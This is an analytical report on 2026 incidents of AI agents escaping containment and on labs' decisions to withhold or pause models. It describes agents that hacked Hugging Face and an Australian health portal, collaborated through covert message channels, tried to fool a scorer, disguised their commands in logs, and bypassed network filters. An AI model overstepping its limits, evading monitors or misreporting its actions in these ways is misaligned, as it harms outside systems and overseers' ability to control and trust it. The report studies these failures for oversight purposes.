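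By mid-September Anthropic had reported a fourth incident, again in a test by an outside partner. Meta has also disclosed a case linked to Irregular's tests, but said that its model had neither escaped a secure testing space nor carried out an advanced cyberattack. The lack of an escape offers limited reassurance, because an agent with an open internet connection can reach real systems without one. Irregular says that it told the affected labs about the problem in late July and has since fixed it.

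### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents did have to break out of their sandbox, which was supposed to have no direct access to the internet. In July, the company was using ExploitGym in that sandbox to measure its models' hacking ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, a research prototype did most of what followed. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, played a smaller part, and for the test it ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

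On 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in supporting software and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login details left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own software to enter the company's live systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account at a second company and broke into a customer's application at a third.

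Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It announced the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the attacker had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity inside its own systems. OpenAI staff connected the two events on 20 July, and the company publicly disclosed the connection the next day.

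OpenAI invited Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had found a way to exchange messages. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators quote reasoning in which agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway. At least one agent declined, judging the activity malicious.

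Much of the unauthorized access began with tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents had learned to persist, and when the permitted methods failed, they tried methods that were not permitted.

The two investigations disagree about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes agents that looked online for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for a way to fool it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never added such a check, and the agents could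 have passed by submitting the answers. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answer key better would not have prevented the attack.

The accounts also seem hard to reconcile on whether the agents falsified their own records. OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its monitors see. The outside team found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The team published its report before seeing OpenAI's. The difference matters because a lab needs trustworthy records to reconstruct what an agent has done.

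OpenAI accepts that its models were misaligned, but calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. That combination may have been rare, but OpenAI's review of the prototype's training found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings for forbidden routes and had sometimes been rewarded for using them. Training had therefore strengthened the behavior behind the incident, which makes OpenAI's description hard to accept in full. That same month, agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests also acted against real targets.

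OpenAI also argues that its customers have more protection. In preliminary experiments after the attack, the instructions and software that surround its products cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence, though only from OpenAI, that a customer's agent is much less likely to carry out such an attack. It offers little reassurance about testing, where the attack happened and those protections were off.

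Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". These views can both be right, because trying to pass a test was enough to lead the agents to break into the company.

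### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's agents had been escaping containment for weeks. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other in the same supporting software, and by 26 May some had used that software to reach the internet. That day, other agents found login details for Hugging Face online and used them to create a repository on its site. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI has no evidence that the Hugging Face incident was connected to the July attack.

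On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents overloaded the software, and it failed. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of it. The company took the software offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

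Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. OpenAI also says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not understand the significance of the messages between agents.

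Better detection alone would not have been enough. On 27 June the monitoring tool worked and staff traced the cause to OpenAI's own tests, but they let the run continue.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In an internal test on 18 June (19 June in Australia), OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It read parts of internal program files and settings there and wrote a small test file to the server.

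OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that three other public bodies, including the health institute, may also have been affected, though nobody had confirmed this when the breach became public.

The task required the agent to look for information online, so a leaky sandbox does not explain this incident. The agent bypassed the portal's security measures after another site had refused it access. This suggests a knowing violation, although the evidence is the agent's actions rather than any published reasoning. OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend".

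Nobody noticed the breach at the time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would also examine why the government's systems had missed it. OpenAI found the breach on 11 August while searching billions of past runs for misbehaviour. It told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a mailbox where the public reports security flaws. Staff first looked at the email the following afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

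OpenAI said it had spent the weeks after the discovery "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable before a company tells a government that it has broken into the government's computers, but Anthropic contacted the organisations in its own cases four days after it started looking. OpenAI could also have warned the agency early and sent the details later, so that the agency could fix the weakness in the meantime.

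### OpenAI's training run of 20 September

In August, OpenAI promised stronger network limits, better monitoring and a more reliable response to incidents. On 20 September, an agent in training got onto the internet again.

The agent had to find information about a person who had published a blog post, using clues and a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot. The network blocked the request, but the agent found an indirect route through a gap in the filters. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent first tested the route by asking for the capital of France. It then sent the chatbot 18 more questions, 14 with clues from its task and four about further ways to use the web.

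There was no known harm to the chatbot or anyone else. Monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

All three failures occurred in this run: the sandbox had a gap, the agent looked for another way out after being blocked, and the response was slow. OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," it admitted, as quoted in Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026). The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt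 that succeeded. Monitoring did detect this one, but the agent could still do harm until someone or something stopped it.

OpenAI added that its training already penalised this kind of behaviour correctly. The penalty had not been enough to prevent it, at least by that point in training, and the company decided not to continue training the model.

OpenAI counts any behaviour that gets round restrictions, or pursues goals beyond reasonable expectations, as misalignment. Opus 4.7's decision to continue attacking a real company would probably also qualify under that definition, although Anthropic attributes its incidents mainly to operational causes. Counts of "misaligned" agents based on the labs' own labels therefore partly reflect differences in definition.

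### Delays in noticing and disclosing

The table covers the five best-documented cases. For Hugging Face, the time until the lab noticed runs from 8 July, when the agents got out, to the alert of 19 July. The earlier alerts that OpenAI did not act on do not count as noticing.

| Incident | What failed | Until the lab noticed | From then until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and three organisations, from April | Sandbox and monitoring; also the agent, in Opus 4.7's runs | About 3 months for the earliest | 6 days |
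| Gemini and three companies, May | Sandbox and monitoring | By late July | At least 7 weeks |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | Agent and monitoring | 54 days | 44 days |
| Hugging Face, 8–13 July | Agent and monitoring; the sandbox also had unknown flaws | 11 days | 2 days |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Sandbox, agent and response to the alert | 15 minutes | Less than a week |

OpenAI took two days to disclose the Hugging Face attack, which Hugging Face had already announced and reported to law enforcement. The public waited 44 days to learn about the Medicare incident, which the victim hadn't noticed, and the news came from the Australian government. Google disclosed its incident after a newspaper had reported it. These few cases suggest that labs disclose faster when somebody outside already knows. Anthropic is the exception. It published within a week of finding breaches that nobody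 else had reported, though OpenAI's disclosure had just made such breaches front-page news.

### How many incidents came before release

Anthropic had four incidents, counted separately here, OpenAI had three, and Google and Meta had one each, for a total of nine. All nine happened during training or testing, before the agent involved had gone to a customer, so a decision not to sell the agent would not have prevented any of them.

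Not all of the models involved were on sale at the time. Nobody outside the labs could use the model in OpenAI's September training run, Anthropic's research model or the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which joined that attack, was already a product. Anthropic's July account does not date the runs of Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, so it is unclear whether customers had those models at the time. The Medicare agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, but OpenAI may also have sold the model behind it. Hindustan Times and ETV Bharat do not specify which version of Gemini broke into the three companies or which Meta model was involved in Meta's case.

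So at least three of the nine incidents involved a model that the lab had not released. The number could be higher.

### What the companies' accounts leave open

Most of these facts come from the companies whose agents caused the incidents. The emails Australia released and Hugging Face's own reconstruction are exceptions, but neither could show the agents' reasoning. Google is the only source for the claim that Gemini stopped by itself.

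OpenAI set limits on the independent investigation. The three investigators spent six days at the company and could examine only events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the incidents in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they write that no redaction affected their conclusions except where noted. The investigators took no payment. They had more than a thousand full transcripts, but these were so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

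METR has since called for deeper investigations into whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, whether the developer's planned fixes would work, and whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances, according to The Decoder. The findings would matter for any decision about release, because a lab that does not know why an agent exceeded its limits cannot be sure that the next version will stay within them.

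No one can calculate a failure rate from the reported incidents. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about 1 in 23,500, but in an unknown number of those runs Claude had no open connection to misuse. The rate among runs with an open connection could be far higher. The labs also searched different numbers of runs for different kinds of behaviour, so the lab that reports the most incidents may simply have searched most thoroughly, and a lab that reports none may not have checked.

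## Ways of withholding a model and what each leaves running

A lab can withhold an agent by refusing to sell it, limiting its own use of it, or stopping its training. Each stricter step stops something that the milder ones allow. Refusing to sell, the mildest step, would have prevented none of the nine incidents of 2026. A lab can also take a strict step with one model while it keeps selling another, so to understand a headline about a "pause", readers need to know which model it covers and what the lab has stopped doing with it.

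### Blocked capabilities and selected customers

The mildest form of withholding is to release a model with some of its capabilities blocked. Labs do this largely with classifiers, separate programs that block any user requests or model actions that look dangerous. OpenAI planned to sell GPT-6 Astra widely but at first give only trusted testers access to its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

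Blocking protects the public from customers who would misuse the model, as long as the classifier recognises what they are doing. But the model can still do what the classifier blocks, so anyone who tricks the classifier can misuse it. So can anyone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because a thief can run the model without the classifier.

Blocking also does little to stop an agent from overstepping during ordinary work. A classifier that detects hacking and weapons research may not flag an agent that deletes the wrong files while tidying a folder.

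A stricter lab gives the model, or its most dangerous capabilities, only to customers it has vetted. OpenAI does this through Daybreak, a programme for people who defend computer systems, and Rosalind, a model for life scientists. Vetting makes a malicious customer less likely, and a lab can watch a few hundred customers more closely than a few million. But vetting doesn't make the agent behave any better, and it may still go beyond honest instructions from, for example, a bank's security team.

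Outsiders may also gain access to a withheld model. The technology blog Tech Trenches writes that an unauthorised group gained access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, just after the company had called it too dangerous for the public.

### Delayed and cancelled releases

Claude Mythos Preview is the year's main example of a delayed general release. In April, Anthropic refused to release it publicly until the company had safeguards to control the model's most dangerous capabilities. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" that even the best human specialists would struggle to spot. Unlike earlier models, it could also write the code to exploit them.

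According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the company had probably lost a large part of its several-month lead as a result.

During those months, the public could not misuse Mythos, and ordinary customers could not run agents on it that might go wrong. A delay like this can also give software makers time to fix flaws, if someone tells them what the model has found.

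Anthropic's staff, however, kept using Mythos. The behaviour that most concerned the company appeared during that internal use, so withholding the model from the public could not have prevented it.

When one lab delays a model, it keeps that capability off the market only until another lab sells it. On the day Anthropic announced its decision, Axios reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for a small set of companies.

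OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it worried about what the model would do without being asked, whereas Anthropic's main worry about Mythos was misuse. A lab can block hacking requests and still sell the model for other uses, but a tendency to act without permission could show up in any task. This may be why OpenAI cancelled the release instead of restricting it.

Cancelling a version permanently protects customers from its faults, but the lab can still study the model, use it or build on it, and earlier versions stay on sale. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 but continued the series, and AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December. AISI had ordered the attacks in that test, so the results do not show whether OpenAI has fixed the fault that stopped the release of GPT-6.1.

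### Use inside the lab

A lab may also use a model internally without ever planning to sell it. On 14 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had an unreleased "Model 2", which was noticeably better than its other models at many internal tasks. Employees used it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release.

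Internal use has safety advantages. The lab knows its users, few of whom are likely to want help with a bioweapon, and it can train them and watch every run.

But an agent used internally can reach more valuable things. OpenAI lets models it deploys internally use the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. It calls this a major change in risk because the models can directly affect the systems it uses to build and run its products. An agent that misbehaves there could send confidential data to an outsider or damage code that the next model depends on.

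Using a model internally also speeds up work on its successors. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff this autumn, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches. If that is right, a lab can withhold every new model from the public and still move quickly towards more capable ones.

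OpenAI's rules of 18 November require several checks before a model moves from isolated research to internal deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of the rules, reports that OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it. The company also installs the classifiers that its public products use against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Employees who use its coding agent must normally run a program that assesses risky actions and refers them back to the user.

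A lab that doesn't trust these checks can restrict internal deployment by giving the model to fewer employees, for fewer tasks or with less access. The strictest version is to keep it in the research environment. This protects the company's everyday systems, but containment then depends almost entirely on the sandbox.

OpenAI gives three reasons why research itself needs tight controls. Models still in research have not finished their safety training and review. Researchers sometimes run much larger groups of agents than customers do. For example, OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. During training, agents take huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

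### The employees' debate and the missing safeguards

Some people at the labs have asked whether future models should go beyond internal use at all, Axios reported on 24 November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*. Not everyone wanted to stop training new models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some insiders believed the problem could be fixed.

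People at both labs have discussed a middle course, releasing the strongest models only for certain uses. But Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports researchers' warnings that testing and using these systems internally would still carry risks.

Some sources described tests in which they found it difficult, or at times impossible, to control a system. One researcher told Axios, in remarks quoted by International Business Times UK, that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If so, keeping such a model internal would leave it in contact with the people and systems it could do most harm by deceiving.

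Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That is sound, but it is a reason for stricter controls inside the lab, not for releasing the model. The company added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

The Axios report shows that the worry exists at both companies, but the two dozen or so unnamed sources it cites are too small a part of the two workforces to show how common it is. Outsiders also cannot examine the tests those sources described.

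Two researchers at GovAI, an AI policy think tank, made a more specific complaint in September. Alan Chan told reporters that models inside labs had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this may have contributed to some recent incidents but did not name any. Gioino (2026) notes in *We can't trust them completely* that OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted to such gaps in the tests that led to this year's break-ins.

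Labs deliberately turn off safeguards in hacking tests, so these admissions do not show that the agents employees use every day run without them. OpenAI now says that it monitors all internal use of frontier models with tools. This is the company's own account, published seven weeks after Chan spoke.

Chan also thought that the safety tests labs publish before a release may not represent the settings where they have used the model. A lab could publish good results for the product with every safeguard on, after spending months running the same model without those safeguards.

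### OpenAI's two training pauses

A training pause stops an agent from doing harm during training, which limits on sales or staff use cannot do. It also delays whatever the lab would have built next.

OpenAI announced the first of its two pauses on 18 August. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and it was still holding back its largest planned training run. By that description, the two-week pause did not cover research models that OpenAI never intended to sell, such as the prototype that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

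Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models did not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls this a role reversal, because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. After an agent in training reached the internet on 20 September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It used the 11 days to look for the cause and add blocks at two independent layers of its network defences.

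During a training pause, no agent can break out of a training run. The risk returns when training resumes, so the lasting benefit depends on what the lab has changed by then. The pause does not affect models that customers already have.

OpenAI set out its changes on 18 November. It now runs frontier training behind three barriers. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole group of machines off from the internet. OpenAI keeps testing these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to get through them. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and the work stops automatically.

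The company has also built a central stop system called Control Room, which halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into an experiment.

In the September incident, the run continued for two and a half hours after the alert. A faster switch alone would have saved little of that time, because nobody had yet given the order to stop. The automatic stop should save most of it. An agent that took as long to detect as the one in September would still have up to a quarter of an hour on the internet, long enough to publish a file or use a stolen password.

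In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Under the November rules, OpenAI may stop training or drop a release if the evidence of safety falls short. It expects the requirements to slow its releases.

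### Anthropic's three delays of November

On 30 November Amodei described three separate delays at Anthropic, which some reports merged. The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic has not begun to train. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, instead opens by reporting a six-week delay in which Anthropic is pausing the release of its latest model and limiting employees' use of it. Johnson later quotes Amodei describing the release and internal delays separately, with no mention of six weeks.

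| What Anthropic held back | The reason it gave | What this leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models | Training, internal use and the sale of models already released |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | It was still testing the model and strengthening its monitoring and controls | Limited internal use of that model |
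| Pretraining of its next model, from November to January | It wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment | All work with existing models |

The pause in general release resembles the Mythos decision. It protects the public from misuse and ends when the classifiers reach Anthropic's standard, whether that takes two weeks or six months. Amodei said it had already pushed back some launches.

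The delay in internal deployment is the only one of the three that limits what an existing model does for Anthropic's own staff. It directly addresses the risk that the company's spokesperson had described to Axios the week before. But the model is still in limited use, and how much risk remains depends on which tasks and systems Anthropic left open to it.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text and other data. Postponing it delays the creation of a more capable model. Anthropic gave the security of the weights as a main reason for postponing. Every other form of withholding also depends on that security, because a lab can refuse to sell a model, keep its employees away from it and monitor every run without restraining someone who has stolen a copy.

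Amodei said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead, but Anthropic could lose less of its lead than that because it can keep improving the models it already has.

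Amodei also announced an experimental rule for internal use. After Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. This would give testers far more time than the 24-hour review that Mythos Preview had. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, so the model can still be in use from the first day.

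### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Anthropic also decides by itself when its security and alignment are good enough to go ahead.

The company's share prospectus offers some confirmation of the delay. Anthropic filed it on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, and listed among the risks to investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so even this critic believes that Anthropic rescheduled something. The filing also shows that Anthropic had already chosen to delay the work weeks before most of the press reported it on 30 November.

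Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first asked the industry to slow down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches concludes that everything that sells this quarter came out on schedule. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* made the same complaint in June, setting the two labs' warnings beside their plans to list their shares.

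The launches show that Anthropic kept selling new models despite its caution, but a company can do that while holding back a stronger model, so they don't show that the delays were meaningless. Outsiders also can't check the claim about the schedule, which is the same weakness Tech Trenches finds in Anthropic's own account. Nobody outside the company saw the original launch dates, and Amodei says some of them slipped.

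The share price doesn't show what the delays cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI, which doesn't suggest that investors feared a loss. But index funds also had to buy the stock that day because MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding it to its global ones.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes does not. He thinks that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways outsiders can't easily see. That makes it hard to judge a delay by the company's reputation alone.

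Outside evaluators could supply better evidence. METR's review of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October, so it overlapped with the decision to postpone pretraining, but its findings concerned the speed of development. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company has since given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", which could let them see whether pretraining starts in January and whether staff observe the 14-day wait. Amodei's essay does not say that anyone will check the wait or publish a record of it.

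At OpenAI, the evaluators' work bears more directly on internal use. Apollo Research will have six people there for four months. It will assess claims including that models have not tried to subvert controls during internal use and that the company could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. These assessments could give the public its first outside evidence of what withheld models do at the company from day to day.

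OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. According to thezvi, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, thinks the access is too narrow. She told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). The company's own models can use it once they are deployed internally.

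## The argument that an agent the lab cannot contain should not be released

Huang, Amodei and the worried employees all think a lab should hold back an agent it cannot control. Written out in full, the argument for this has four premises:

1. The lab cannot show, to a stated standard, that the agent stays within its authorised scope.
2. When the agent leaves that scope, it can seriously harm people who never accepted the risk.
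3. Holding the agent back prevents more harm than it causes.
4. The lab is free to hold it back.

If all four are true, the lab should not release the agent until one of them stops being true.

The conclusion also depends on the moral rule that a company should not expose outsiders to serious harm when it can avoid doing so by making a smaller sacrifice. Neither side disputes this rule, but they disagree about whether the premises are true, which can depend on the agent.

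### A fair standard for an imperfect product

The first premise puts the burden of proof on the lab, so even a perfectly well-behaved agent could be held back if the lab has too little evidence of how it behaves. This seems fair, since the lab earns money from the release and knows far more about the agent than the people it might harm. But the lab has to know what it must prove, and the standard cannot be zero failures. No product is free of faults, so that standard would also ban cars and kettles. No test could confirm it either, because a clean record shows only that the failure rate is probably below some level.

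Huang's comparison with a robotaxi suggests a possible standard. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, he told Klein that a robotaxi should not be on the road if it may face a situation its engineers have not solved, especially because they train these cars rather than program them with fixed rules. Taken literally, this standard is almost as strict as requiring zero risk, because nobody can list every situation a car could meet on public roads.

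A more practical reading is that a company should not release a product with a known, unsolved fault. OpenAI followed that rule when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But it released GPT-6 Astra knowing that the model sometimes looked for ways around warnings and refusals. The company could reasonably reply that the stakes were mostly low, but it would then be accepting that some known faults are tolerable. The standard therefore has to specify how often a fault may occur and how much harm it may do.

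Robotaxi companies can compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers. An agent could similarly be compared with a person doing the same job with the same permissions. In OpenAI's simulation of past coding tasks, Astra took about six seriously intrusive actions per 10,000 tasks. Without a count of how often human programmers do such things, nobody can tell whether Astra's rate is better or worse than theirs. Even an agent that matched a careful employee could do more damage overall, because it works faster and thousands of copies can make the same mistake at once.

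A robotaxi company can start with a few streets in good weather, and a lab can similarly limit what its agent may access. A lab needs much less proof to release an agent that can only read a calendar than one that can move money or publish software, so a lab that cannot justify a general release may still be able to justify a narrow one.

A fair standard would set a maximum failure rate for each level of harm in a stated use. The lab should choose these rates before it tests the agent, because otherwise it can pick whichever standard the agent passes.

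Regulators help set the standards that carmakers must meet. CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast* reports that Huang told Klein that robotaxis have "lots of regulations" and that the US road safety agency should write more if these are not enough. His comparison with carmakers is therefore persuasive partly because they answer to an outside regulator, whereas a lab largely sets the standard for its own agent and then judges whether the agent meets it.

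Perhaps no lab can meet a serious standard for containment, because good test results are hard to trust when models can recognise tests. The argument would then rule out ever releasing a capable agent, which is more than most of its supporters want. One way to avoid this is a limited release under close monitoring, which can supply evidence that tests cannot.

### Harm so far and harm to come

The recorded harm is small. In the nine incidents, the agents mostly got into systems and took login details or private data, and nobody was hurt. There have been far more lesser incidents. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, cites an Axios report that put AI security incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere in the tens of thousands. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm, but Marcus asks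 about the others.

The question is fair, and "not known" is a weak assurance, given that Services Australia did not notice the break-in at its own portal. But the lack of much visible damage from tens of thousands of incidents also suggests that most were minor.

The case for the second premise depends more on what the next agents will be able to do. In April, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two Astra models could take over Zero Energy, which is better defended. The attacks are also getting cheaper and faster. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 60% less money and time.

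AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the models ran with their safeguards off. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or get past a capable security team. The simulated company was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most real ones. Yet Haigh thinks its network may have been more secure than those of many real companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

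The harm an agent does depends on how often it oversteps and what it can do when it does. In AISI's July runs, an agent failed to get malicious code into a public project because the maintainer refused it. An agent that overstepped just as often but had the skills shown in Zero Energy might not need the maintainer's agreement. Expected harm could therefore rise even if the rate of overstepping stayed the same or fell somewhat.

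The people at risk are often strangers to the lab and its customers. A customer who connects an agent to her own email has accepted the risk, but the people who write to her have not. Neither had the owners of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's malicious software. Society allows cars on the road without asking every pedestrian, but it requires licences, insurance and compensation, and people can reasonably want something similar before they accept the risks of agents. The lack of individual consent is therefore a reason for caution, but it isn't enough to rule out a release, because the same rule would ban every product that carries any risk to outsiders.

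The premise is also only that an agent *can* do serious harm, which is true of a kitchen knife too. To decide whether withholding the agent is justified, a lab has to estimate how likely the harm is and what the public would lose by waiting.

### What the public loses when a lab waits

In July, Jensen Huang said that overreacting to AI's risks could slow its adoption and weaken America's competitive edge, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). He thinks scaring workers and companies away from AI is a greater danger than the catastrophes its critics predict.

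He warns of a general loss of confidence in AI, which could last for years. Holding back one agent does much less harm, because customers can keep using the previous version and lose only the improvements in the new one during the delay. That loss is very small if the new agent is only slightly better at booking travel, but if it is the first that can find a treatment for a disease, a delay of a few months could lead to deaths.

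Computer security is the hardest case, because defenders need the same skills as attackers. Haigh advises organisations to find and fix weaknesses within hours, not days. Speed matters because a repair to open-source software is often public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned such repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A lab that keeps its best agent from everyone leaves defenders to face such attacks with weaker tools.

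A limited release reduces this problem. OpenAI already gives vetted defenders access to its strongest hacking abilities, so a lab can usually release an agent to some people without releasing it to everyone. The unpaid maintainer of a small open-source project may still miss out, though, and may need the help more than a bank does.

### How long closed models stay ahead

A lab may also achieve little by waiting if somebody else soon releases an equally capable model. Other frontier labs and the makers of open-weight models are usually only a few months behind. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own computer, and nobody can withdraw it once it is released. Users can also remove its safeguards, which AISI calls "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four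 months ago*.

Epoch AI and AISI have each measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

| Measurement | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capabilities, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, 70 separate hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
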